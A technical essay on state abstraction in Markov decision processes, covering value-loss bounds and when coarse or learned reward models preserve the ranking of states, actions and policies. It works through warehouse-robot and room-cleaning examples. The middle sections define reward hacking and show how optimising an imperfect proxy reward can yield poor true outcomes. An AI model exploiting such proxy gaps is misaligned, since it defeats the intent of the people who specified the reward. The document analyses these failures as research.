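# Value-loss bounds for approximate state abstractions, and what they guarantee about the ranking of outcomes

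## States, merged states and reward models

State abstraction makes a decision problem smaller by treating several of its situations, or states, as one. Researchers use it in planning and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) explain in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that abstraction helps because the number of states grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables that describe a task, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can be impractical. Merging states discards information, however, and a decision-maker who plans with merged states may forgo some long-run reward. Value-loss bounds are theorems that limit how much.

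Reward models can lose information in the same way. A reward model is a function that scores situations or actions, and it is usually learned because nobody could write the scoring rule by hand. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer fits a reward model to people's ratings of a warehouse robot, using a log that records only whether the robot was at the shelf or the dock, not its battery level. Unloading a parcel at the dock has a true value of 1 with a charged battery and 0.6 with a low one, because a weak lift damages the goods. The model can output only one number for both cases, and if half the ratings come from each, a least-squares fit gives 0.8.

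The model still ranks some of the situations correctly. Unloading at the dock scores above idling at the shelf, but the score is now the same whether or not the battery is charged. Whether this tie matters depends on how the scores are used, and most of the theory of state abstraction concerns a narrower question, the return of the resulting policy.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and the reward depend on history only through the current state and action.

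The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. Abel and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which costs no generality, and then no return can exceed

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the ceiling is 2, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, so a loss of 0.3 is serious in the first case and negligible in the second. Any bound above the ceiling holds trivially.

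A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following it, starting in $s$. The best achievable value is $V^*(s)$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The value loss of a policy is its largest shortfall from the optimal value over all states, $\max_s \left[V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)\right]$. A single bad state can make it large, even if the process hardly ever visits that state. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also considers a less demanding version that averages the shortfall over the possible starting states.

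### Merging states

Ground states are the states of the original problem. An abstraction $\phi$ is a function that maps each ground state to an abstract state, and a cell is the set of all ground states that $\phi$ maps to the same abstract state. In the warehouse, $\phi$ keeps the location and drops the battery level, so four ground states form two cells, Shelf and Dock.

The merged problem needs rewards and transitions of its own, and the usual recipe is to average. Cell weights $\omega$ are a probability distribution over the ground states of each cell: they are non-negative and sum to 1 within the cell. For a cell $c$, the abstract MDP has

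$$\bar R(c,a) = \sum_{s \in c} \omega(s) R(s,a), \qquad \bar T(c,a,c') = \sum_{s \in c} \omega(s) \sum_{s' \in c'} T(s,a,s').$$

$\bar T$ is the weighted average, over the ground states in the starting cell, of the probability of moving to any state in the target cell. Abel and colleagues put no further restriction on the weights.

An optimal policy of the abstract MDP assigns one action to each cell. Applying it to the ground states through $\phi$ gives the lifted policy, $\pi(s) = \bar\pi^*(\phi(s))$. The lifted policy is cell-constant, meaning that it assigns the same action to all ground states in a cell.

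A coarse reward is a reward function on ground states that gives every state in a cell the same reward for a given action. The averaged reward $\bar R$ defines a coarse reward on ground states by $\hat R(s,a) = \bar R(\phi(s),a)$. A fitted reward model whose only state input is $\phi(s)$ must also be coarse, and a least-squares fit makes it exactly the weighted average. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives the same projection for value functions, where the cell-constant function closest in weighted squared error is the weighted mean on each cell. For a reward model, the cell weights are the frequencies of the ground states in the training data. If three quarters of the dock ratings had come from a charged robot, the model would output $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ for unloading instead of 0.8, with no change in the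 warehouse.

### Four ground states, worked through

The robot in this example has two actions, "work" and "charge". If it is at the shelf, "work" means carrying a parcel to the dock, and if it is at the dock, "work" means unloading and driving back. "Charge" means plugging in. A robot with a low battery cannot carry a parcel, so it stays at the shelf if it tries to work there, but it can still drive back empty from the dock. All transitions are deterministic, and $\gamma = 0.5$.

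| Ground state | Work | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf, charged | reward 0, to dock, charged | reward 0, stays |
| Shelf, low | reward 0, stays | reward 0, to shelf, charged |
| Dock, charged | reward 1, to shelf, low | reward 0, stays |
| Dock, low | reward 0.6, to shelf, low | reward 0, to dock, charged |

The best policy charges at the shelf when the battery is low and works in every other state. A robot at the dock with a charged battery earns 1 and returns to the same state three steps later, so the value of that state satisfies $V^* = 1 + V^*/8$, which gives $V^* = 8/7 \approx 1.143$. The other values are $4/7 \approx 0.571$ at the shelf with a charged battery, $2/7 \approx 0.286$ at the shelf with a low battery, and $0.6 + 0.5 \times 2/7 \approx 0.743$ at the dock with a low battery.

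Now merge, with weight ½ on each ground state. Unloading earns $\bar R = 0.8$ and leads to Shelf for certain. Carrying from Shelf earns nothing and reaches Dock with probability ½, because one of the two merged states gets there and the other stalls. Charging earns nothing and never changes the cell. Working is therefore best in both cells, with abstract values that satisfy

$$\bar V(\text{Dock}) = 0.8 + 0.5\,\bar V(\text{Shelf}), \qquad \bar V(\text{Shelf}) = 0.5\left[\tfrac12 \bar V(\text{Dock}) + \tfrac12 \bar V(\text{Shelf})\right].$$

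The solution is 0.96 for Dock and 0.32 for Shelf. The lifted policy is to work in all four ground states, which at the shelf with a low battery means stalling forever and earning nothing.

| Ground state | Best value $V^*$ | Abstract value | True return of the lifted policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, charged | 1.143 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.143 |
| Dock, low | 0.743 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.143 |
| Shelf, charged | 0.571 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
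| Shelf, low | 0.286 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.286 |

The value loss is 0.286, from the last row. Better weights would not have reduced it. A policy that works at the shelf stalls when the battery is low, and a policy that charges at the shelf never leaves, so every deterministic cell-constant policy earns nothing from that state. Abel treats the existence of a good cell-constant policy as necessary but not sufficient for learning with an abstraction, and the warehouse fails this condition.

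The abstract MDP also gets the dynamics wrong, giving 0.32 where the true figure is zero. One failed attempt to carry a parcel shows that the battery is low and that the next attempt will fail too, but the abstract MDP still assigns probability ½ to success after any number of failures. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that merging states usually destroys the Markov property, and that weights fixed in advance cannot change with the history. They warn that the resulting policy may be "completely ineffective", with no limit on its loss when nothing further constrains the merge. The value-loss bounds avoid this problem by requiring merged states to be similar in some specified respect.

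Congeduti and Oliehoek describe an alternative to a single average, the bounded-parameter MDP, which keeps the whole range of rewards and transition probabilities found in a cell and has an optimistic and a pessimistic solution. In the optimistic solution for the warehouse, the robot can always reach the dock and receives a reward of 1 there, which gives values of $4/3$ at Dock and $2/3$ at Shelf. In the pessimistic solution, the robot never leaves the shelf and the reward for unloading is 0.6, which gives values of 0.6 and 0. The intervals between these solutions contain every true value in the table, but they overlap, so they don't guarantee that every dock state has a higher value than every shelf state.

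When a good cell-constant policy exists, whether the abstract MDP leads to it can depend on the weights. Van Roy shows that equal weights can be a poor choice, and that weights based on how often the resulting policy visits each state give a much better guarantee when $\gamma$ is close to 1. However, these weights and the policy depend on each other, and he notes that no known algorithm is sure to find a consistent pair in general.

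### Two uses of a coarse reward

So far we have used a coarse reward together with coarse transitions, building the abstract MDP, planning in it and lifting the policy. We call this abstract planning. Reward models are often used differently. They are trained on coarse descriptions, but their scores are optimised in the full environment, where transitions depend on the ground state and the policy may react to every detail. We call this full-environment optimisation. Only the reward is coarse, so the policy need not be cell-constant.

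A reward model can produce a policy with no value loss even when it fails to distinguish states that differ in true value. In the warehouse example, under full-environment optimisation, the robot's planner has the true transitions, including the stall, and a reward of 0.8 for unloading whatever the battery level. Its best policy charges at the shelf when the battery is low and works everywhere else. This is the truly optimal policy, so the value loss drops from 0.286 to zero. But under the coarse reward, the best return from the dock is 0.914 whether the battery is charged or low, while the true values are 1.143 when it is charged and 0.743 when it is low.

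Full-environment optimisation is not always the safer of the two. In another small example, again with $\gamma = 0.5$, the starting state has two actions. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state $x$, where any action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Going right gives no reward and leads to state $y$, where any action gives no reward and returns to $y$. The true value of going left is $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$, and the true value of going right is 0. Merging $x$ and $y$ with equal weights gives both a coarse reward of 0.5.

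- Full-environment optimisation scores left at $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. Right leads to a state that appears to pay 0.5 forever, a value of 1, so right scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and wins. The policy forgoes the entire 0.6.
- Abstract planning treats the merged cell as paying 0.5 and ending the task with probability ½. Its value $v$ satisfies $v = 0.5 + 0.25v$, so $v = 2/3$. Left scores 0.433 and right 0.333, and the lifted policy goes left, which is correct.

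The failure arose because the true transitions let the optimiser reach the one member of the cell whose reward the average overstates, and stay there. The averaged transitions removed that opportunity. A bound proved for one use therefore does not automatically carry over to the other.

Abel draws a similar distinction for learning algorithms, between learning in the abstract MDP and learning in the real MDP with every state first passed through $\phi$. But in both of his cases the learner receives only the abstract state, whereas in full-environment optimisation the policy receives the ground state and only the reward is coarsened.

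### Where the theory came from

The subject began in operations research. Abel credits Fox and Whitt with the first principles of how merging states affects values. Whitt's 1978 work concerned approximations of dynamic programs, which are problems solved by working backwards from later values to earlier ones. Computer scientists came to the subject from automata theory. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gave an algorithm that finds the coarsest merge in which states of the same cell have, for each action, the same probability of moving to each other cell, and showed that the smaller MDP can be used to solve the original. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean et al.) relaxed equality to closeness within a tolerance ε and planned with bounded-parameter MDPs. *Towards a Unified Theory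 of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the competing definitions into five exact types, ranging from merging states with identical rewards and transitions to merging states that merely share a best action. In 2016, Abel and colleagues generalised two of those types to the approximate case, added two more approximate criteria, and bounded the value loss of the lifted policy for all four. Their bounds shrink to zero with ε and hold at every ground state, but they concern abstract planning and compare only the return of one policy with the best return available.

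## What it means to preserve a ranking

Unlike a value-loss bound, a ranking covers every pair of outcomes. Whether a coarse score preserves the ranking depends on what the outcomes are and which errors count as failures.

### What there is to rank

People commonly want to rank four kinds of outcome: states by $V^*$, the actions available in one state by $Q^*$, trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their return, and policies by their expected return from a fixed starting state, written $J(\pi)$.

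Getting one of these rankings right does not guarantee that the others are right. Adding 10 to the score of every action in one state preserves the order of actions within each state, so a policy that always takes the top-scored action does not change. But it makes comparisons between that state and any other unreliable. The coarse reward in the warehouse likewise led to the best policy while ranking two dock states of unequal value as equal.

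In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish three things a designer might want to specify for a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They motivate the orderings with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish walking straight into the fire from standing at the start forever. Most designers would care about that difference, and a guarantee about only the best behaviour does not cover it.

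The same paper proves that some rankings cannot come from any reward function. Suppose an agent passes through two states, choosing action $a$ or $b$ in each, and the designer wants the two choices to differ. A trajectory's return is the reward for the first choice plus $\gamma$ times the reward for the second. The returns of $ab$ and $ba$ add up to the same total as the returns of $aa$ and $bb$, because each total contains every reward exactly once. So no reward function can give both $ab$ and $ba$ higher returns than $aa$ and $bb$. When Abel, Dabney and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting they tried contained some sets that no reward function could realise. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on sequences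 of events, can express some policy orderings that rewards cannot, and vice versa.

Merging states does not cause failures of this kind. From here on, the true ranking always comes from a true reward function, so any error in the ranking comes from the score.

### The guarantees

Take a finite set of outcomes. Let $u(x)$ be the true value of outcome $x$ and $v(x)$ its score.

| Guarantee | What must hold for all outcomes $x$ and $y$ |
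|---|---|
| Full order | $v(x) > v(y)$ exactly when $u(x) > u(y)$ |
| No reversal | if $u(x) > u(y)$, then $v(x) \ge v(y)$ |
| Margin $m$ | if $u(x) - u(y) > m$, then $v(x) > v(y)$ |
| Best kept | every top-scored outcome has the highest true value |
| Near-optimality $\varepsilon$ | every top-scored outcome has a true value within $\varepsilon$ of the highest |

The full order guarantee also preserves ties, since outcomes of equal value must receive equal scores. A guarantee with a margin of zero is slightly weaker because it preserves every strict preference but may break a true tie. When the outcomes are policies and the shortfall is the largest over all ground states, near-optimality is the same as the bound on value loss described earlier.

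With a margin of zero, every top-scored outcome is truly best. *SLICR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several agents, proves this by contradiction. If a top-scored outcome were not truly best, another outcome would have a higher true value and therefore a higher score. The same argument works for any margin $m$. If the true value of a top-scored $y$ were more than $m$ below that of some $x$, then $x$ would have the higher score. A margin guarantee of $m$ therefore implies near-optimality with $\varepsilon = m$.

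The no-reversal guarantee ensures that no outcome scored below the chosen one is truly better. An optimiser that picks a top-scoring outcome therefore falls short of the best by at most the spread of true values among the outcomes tied for the top score. This guarantee can be weak. A constant score reverses nothing, but it ties every outcome, so the optimiser may pick the worst one available.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies the no-reversal guarantee for policies. It defines reward hacking as optimisation of an imperfect reward that leads to poor performance under the true one, and calls two reward functions "unhackable" if they never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. A stricter case, "simplification", also requires that ties under the true reward stay ties and that at least one strict preference becomes a tie, which is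 roughly what someone who merges states hopes to get.

People often want more than near-optimality but less than a full ordering. Abel, Dabney and colleagues distinguish two ways a reward function can realise a set of acceptable policies. It can make them all exactly optimal, or it can place them all within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and above every unacceptable policy, which adds an ordering requirement to near-optimality. In many cases in their experiments, a reward could do the second but not the first.

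### Exact conditions for scores on cells

A coarse score assigns the same number $w(c)$ to every outcome in a cell $c$. It reproduces the full order if and only if all outcomes in each cell have the same true value and the score is a strictly increasing function of that value.

Both parts of the condition are necessary. If a cell contained two outcomes of different value, they would receive the same score, and a strict preference would become a tie. Each cell must therefore have a single true value $U(c)$. The full order guarantee then requires that $w(c) > w(d)$ exactly when $U(c) > U(d)$, which is the condition on the scores. The two parts are also sufficient, because when both hold, comparing the scores of two outcomes gives the same result as comparing their true values.

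Avoiding reversals is a condition on ranges. Let $\ell_c$ and $h_c$ be the lowest and highest true values in cell $c$. The score reverses no preference if and only if

$$w(c) > w(d) \quad\text{implies}\quad \ell_c \ge h_d .$$

If the inequality on the right fails, the best outcome in $d$ has a higher true value than the worst outcome in $c$ but a lower score, which is a reversal. If the inequality holds, every outcome in $c$ is at least as good as every outcome in $d$, so no pair from the two cells can be reversed. Outcomes in cells with equal scores are tied, and a tie is not a reversal.

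To avoid reversals, the value ranges of differently scored cells may touch at an endpoint but may not otherwise overlap. In the warehouse, the true values run from 0.286 to 0.571 at the shelf and from 0.743 to 1.143 at the dock. Any score that places Dock above Shelf therefore reverses no pair of states, although the bounded-parameter MDP's intervals are too wide to show this. If the reward for unloading with a low battery drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the robot does better to charge first, which is worth $0.5 \times 8/7 = 4/7$, exactly the value of being at the shelf with a charged battery. The ranges then touch at $4/7$, so the score breaks a true tie but still reverses nothing.

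Overlaps can also force ties between cells whose ranges don't overlap. If three cells have ranges 0 to 0.5, 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 1.2, a score without reversals must tie the lowest cell with the middle one and the middle one with the highest. All three then get the same score, although every outcome in the highest cell is better than every outcome in the lowest.

An example from Skalse and colleagues shows how little the true rewards may need to change before a proxy reverses part of a ranking. A robot chooses which rooms to clean, and the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The proxy gives 1 for any room, so its total is the number of rooms cleaned. One room is truly worth between 1 and 2, two rooms between 2.5 and 3.5, and all three 4.5. Because these ranges do not overlap, the proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen's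 reward rises to 3, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. The proxy treats the three rooms as equal in both versions, but in the second, the differences it ignores can outweigh the difference it keeps, which is the number of rooms cleaned.

### Scores that are nearly right

Exact conditions seldom hold for a learned reward or for an approximate merge. The more useful statement starts from a bound on the error. Suppose that for every outcome

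$$|v(x) - u(x)| \le \delta .$$

Then the score correctly orders every pair of outcomes whose true values differ by more than $2\delta$, and any top-scored outcome has a true value within $2\delta$ of the best.

The proof takes one line for each half. If $u(x) - u(y) > 2\delta$, then

$$v(x) \ge u(x) - \delta > u(y) + \delta \ge v(y).$$

And if $\hat x$ has the top score while $x^*$ is truly best, then

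$$u(\hat x) \ge v(\hat x) - \delta \ge v(x^*) - \delta \ge u(x^*) - 2\delta .$$

No smaller constant works. Let $x$ be worth $2\delta$ and $y$ be worth 0, and give both the score $\delta$. Each score is off by exactly $\delta$, and the two outcomes tie, so the optimiser may choose $y$ and lose $2\delta$. The ranking can reverse if the gap is smaller by any small $\eta > 0$. Let $x$ be worth $2\delta - \eta$, with score $\delta - \eta$, and let $y$ be worth 0, with score $\delta$. Both errors are still exactly $\delta$, but $y$ now scores higher than $x$.

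The abstract values for the warehouse were 0.96 for Dock and 0.32 for Shelf. Their largest error is about 0.251, at the shelf with a charged battery, so the lemma certifies the order of pairs whose true values differ by more than 0.503. Only two of the six pairs of states qualify, namely the dock with a charged battery against each of the shelf states, although the abstract values order all four dock–shelf pairs correctly. A worst-case lemma typically guarantees that some comparisons are correct and leaves open whether the others are.

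A coarse score gives every outcome in a cell the same number, so its $\delta$ is at least $r/2$, where $r$ is the range of true values in the widest cell. Scoring each cell at the midpoint of its range achieves $\delta = r/2$, and the lemma then gives a margin of $r$. No coarse score on the same cells has a smaller margin, because the best and worst outcomes in the widest cell differ by $r$ and always tie.

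Weighted averages, which both abstract MDPs and least-squares reward models produce, can do nearly twice as badly. Suppose one cell has values 0 and 1 and another has values 0.8 and 1.8, so that both spans are 1. The first cell averages 0.9 if its better outcome has weight 0.9, and the second averages 0.85 if its worse outcome has weight 0.95. The weights alone then cause an outcome worth 0 to score above an outcome worth 1.8.

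An error of $\delta$ has to be judged against the gaps between outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close in ordinary numerical distance and still order all policies in opposite ways. Multiplying any non-trivial reward by a tiny positive number, and then by the corresponding negative number, gives such a pair. This is consistent with the lemma, because the scaling also shrinks the gaps. In a companion paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they construct distances that correct for scale. If one reward function ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then the loss from moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, measured by the other, is at most a constant times the distance times the full range of policy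 values. Because this bound holds for every pair of policies, it is a margin guarantee.

An approximate score keeps every strict preference whenever $2\delta$ is smaller than the smallest positive gap between true values. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), which concerns training language models on problems with checkable answers, uses a similar condition. Its training score differs from the reward by a term that depends on the context in which the model produced the answer. If the largest difference in that term between two contexts is below the smallest reward gap, a better answer always scores higher. If the two are equal, a better answer may tie but never scores lower. Only the difference between the errors on two outcomes matters, because an offset common to all outcomes changes no comparison. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise relates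 the regret of a learned policy to the reward gaps between actions, so clear preferences can lead to a correct policy even when the reward estimate is imperfect.

None of this guarantees the ranking for a coarse score that merges outcomes of unequal value. For such a score, $2\delta$ is at least as large as one of the gaps, namely the spread of values within some cell.

### Few errors and a bad choice

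An optimiser can make the best choice even when most of the ranking is wrong. Suppose five outcomes have true values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and receive scores of 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The optimiser still picks the best outcome and loses no value, but the other four are in reverse order, so six of the ten pairs are ranked incorrectly.

A score can order nearly all pairs of outcomes correctly and still lead an optimiser to choose the worst outcome. Suppose 100 outcomes have distinct true values, and a score ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Of the $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ pairs, the score misorders only the 99 that include the worst outcome, or 2%. A test on random pairs would therefore show 98% accuracy.

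How much errors matter depends on where they fall. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds the same in tests of reward models, where agreement on the better responses becomes more important as optimisation gets more aggressive. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing their no-reversal condition either by ignoring pairs whose true values differ by less than some $\varepsilon$ or by counting the misordered policies. The 100 outcomes are a good reason to favour the first. As they note, a count would need some assumption about which policies the optimiser is likely to encounter, and an optimiser is more likely than a random draw to encounter the one with an inflated score.

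### Sure outcomes and gambles

Policies usually lead to a probability distribution over outcomes, and a ranking of the outcomes does not determine how these distributions compare. Suppose three outcomes have true values 0, 0.4 and 1, and scores 0, 0.6 and 1, so the scores rank them correctly. One policy always reaches the middle outcome, and another reaches the best or the worst with probability ½ each. The second policy has a higher expected true value than the first (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower expected score (0.5 against 0.6).

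This can happen even when both policies are deterministic, because all the randomness can come from the environment. The loss can also be larger than 0.1. If the middle outcome has a value of 0.01 and a score of 0.99, the score still ranks the outcomes perfectly, but optimising it results in a loss of 0.49.

Varying the odds gives the general rule. Let the worst and best outcomes keep 0 and 1 as both their values and their scores, and let the middle outcome have value $a$ and score $b$. A gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$, and otherwise the worst, is truly better than the middle outcome when $p > a$, and scores better when $p > b$. The two comparisons disagree for every $p$ strictly between $a$ and $b$, so they agree on all gambles only if $a = b$. If the extremes are measured in other units, the score $v$ must be a straight-line function of the value $u$, $v = ku +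 t$ with $k > 0$. This is the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under that theorem, if preferences over gambles meet four axioms of rationality, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) takes the theorem as its starting point for deciding when a reward function can express a goal.

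This problem arises in practice with language models. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model A, which corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, with a model B, which gives slightly better answers on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2, A is far better. They prove that no method that uses only which response is better can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show similarly that even error-free comparisons of trajectories do not provide enough information to determine the best policy in a stochastic environment. Comparisons of gambles over trajectories, however, determine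 the return up to its zero point and unit.

A learned reward that only ranks actions correctly can still be useful. A common way to train language models from human feedback maximises a learned reward while penalising departures from a reference policy. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, this method produces a policy at least as good as the reference if the learned reward ranks actions as the true reward does. The optimal policy shifts probability towards actions with higher learned reward, which are also better under the true reward. This is a much weaker guarantee than finding the best achievable policy.

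A merge that reverses no pair of sure outcomes can still cause a reversal when gambles are included. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 0.4 and 1, and the abstraction puts the last two in one cell with score 1 and leaves the first alone with score 0. This leaves no sure outcomes in the wrong order. But a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and worst outcomes scores 0.5, below the middle outcome's score of 1, even though the gamble is worth 0.5 and the middle outcome only 0.4.

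Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must induce exactly the same order, unless one of them ties all policies. Suppose first that policies may toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Take a policy that is best under both functions and one that is worst under both, and mix them, following the best with probability $\lambda$. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same value as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ under one function and the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$ under the other. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats $\pi$ under one function and loses to it under the other. That is a reversal, so $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the orders coincide. A geometric argument extends the result to policies that depend only on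 the current state. The result also holds when only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are compared. For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, there can be a reward function that ties some policies another function distinguishes, without reversing the order of any pair.

So a coarse reward that ties any two policies with different true values, without tying all policies, reverses some pair. How much this matters depends on the size of the reversal and on whether anyone would come across it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their condition is arguably too strict, since an optimiser will rarely find a behaviour with a low score and a high true value. The size of the reversal is easier to control. If every outcome's score is within $\delta$ of its value, then every expected score is within $\delta$ of the expected value, because an average of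 errors no larger than $\delta$ is no larger than $\delta$. The $2\delta$ lemma therefore applies to policies as it does to sure outcomes. In the example with values 0, 0.4 and 1, the largest error is 0.2, so the margin is 0.4, and the reversed gap is only 0.1. For ranking policies, a bound on the error is usually more useful than a guarantee of the full order of sure outcomes, because only the bound carries over to gambles.

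### When the options change

Even if the optimiser always chooses the best outcome, the order of the rest matters when that outcome is unavailable. If the best outcome is removed from the example with five outcomes, the outcome worth 0.2 has the highest remaining score, so the optimiser chooses it over one worth 0.8.

A score picks a truly best outcome from every possible set of options if and only if it preserves every strict preference. If it preserves them all, the argument from *SLICR*, applied to each set in turn, shows that it picks a best outcome. Conversely, if it picks correctly from every two-member set, it gets each strict preference right. The same reasoning shows that a margin guarantee of $m$ is equivalent to a loss of at most $m$ on every set of options. A near-optimality guarantee bounds the loss on only a single set, usually the set of all policies.

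A safety rule or a budget can rule out some of the available options. Optimisers can also fail to find the best policy, which has much the same effect as removing it. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of optimal ones.

The argument applies only to outcomes whose true values do not depend on what else is available. Policies in a fixed environment meet this condition, since a policy's return is the same whichever alternatives exist. The argument does not cover states ranked by $V^*$ or actions ranked by $Q^*$, because these values assume optimal choices later on and so depend on which choices are available. If the charger in the warehouse broke, the robot could only work, and the value of standing at the dock with a charged battery would fall from 1.143 to 1. Any ranking by $V^*$ would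 then have to be redone with the new values.

A change in the environment can make a correct ranking of policies wrong, even when the values and scores of the outcomes stay the same. Suppose three outcomes have values 0, 0.4 and 1 and scores 0, 0.6 and 1. One policy always reaches the middle outcome, while a risky policy reaches the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. The risky policy has both the higher expected value and the higher expected score, so the scores rank the two policies correctly. If the probability drops to 0.5, the risky policy still has the higher expected value (0.5 against 0.4) but now has the lower expected score (0.5 against 0.6), so the ranking is wrong. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove a stronger result, that some tasks can be realised by a reward function in each of several environments separately, but not by any single reward function in all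 of them.

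## The five exact abstractions

An exact abstraction puts two ground states in the same cell only if they agree exactly on some specified property. The five types described by Li and colleagues differ in what that property is. In one type, the states must agree on $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards.

| Type | What must hold for all states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in a cell |
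|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | for every action $a$ and every cell $c$, $R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a)$ and $\sum_{s' \in c} T(s_1,a,s') = \sum_{s' \in c} T(s_2,a,s')$ |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$ |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | one action is optimal throughout the cell, and $V^*(s_1) = V^*(s_2)$ |
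| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | one action is optimal throughout the cell |

The table follows Abel, who restates the definitions as formulas, except in its treatment of ties. His formula for $a^*$-irrelevance equates the optimal actions of the two states, but when several actions tie for best, the results below require only that all states in a cell share at least one optimal action.

Under model-irrelevance, merged states give the same reward for each action and have the same chance of moving to each cell. An engineer can check this from the rewards and transitions without solving the problem. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance preserves the value of every action under every policy, while $Q^*$-irrelevance preserves action values only under optimal play. Under $a^*$-irrelevance, merged states share a best action and its value, but the other actions may differ in value between them. $\pi^*$-irrelevance requires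 only a shared best action, so a state with value 100 can share a cell with a state with value 1.

Several of these criteria were in use before anyone classified them. Walsh, Li and Littman give examples in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm, which grows a tree that divides states by their Q-values, falls under $Q^*$-irrelevance. McCallum's "utile distinction" falls under $a^*$-irrelevance. Jong and Stone's "policy irrelevance", which uses statistical tests to find state variables that do not affect the best action, falls under $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

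### Model-irrelevance and bisimulation

Abel illustrates state abstraction with a wide hallway, $N$ squares across and $M$ squares long, with an exit at the far end. An agent can step forwards, backwards, left or right. Its sideways position does not affect its distance from the exit, so merging the squares in each row reduces $N \times M$ states to $M$. This merge is model-irrelevant because a sideways step stays in the same row and a forward step reaches the next row from any square.

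If we instead merge only one row and leave the other squares separate, forward steps from the merged row land in different unmerged squares, so the model condition fails. Whether two states may share a cell under model-irrelevance therefore depends on how the other states are merged.

Many researchers call model-irrelevance bisimulation. The term comes from the idea that two equivalent processes can simulate each other. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines a bisimulation as an equivalence relation under which related states have, for every action, the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each equivalence class. Each equivalence relation corresponds to a division of the states into cells, so this definition is equivalent to model-irrelevance. The paper traces the idea to "lumpability", a condition under which merging the states of a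 Markov chain leaves a process that is still Markov. Walsh and colleagues give bisimulation as their example of the model type, and *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses both names for the same definition.

Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the coarsest bisimulation if it starts with the states grouped by their rewards. In the warehouse, it puts every state in its own group. Rewards already separate the two dock states from each other and from the shelf states. The two shelf states have the same rewards, but working takes the robot to the dock only if its battery is charged, so the algorithm splits them too.

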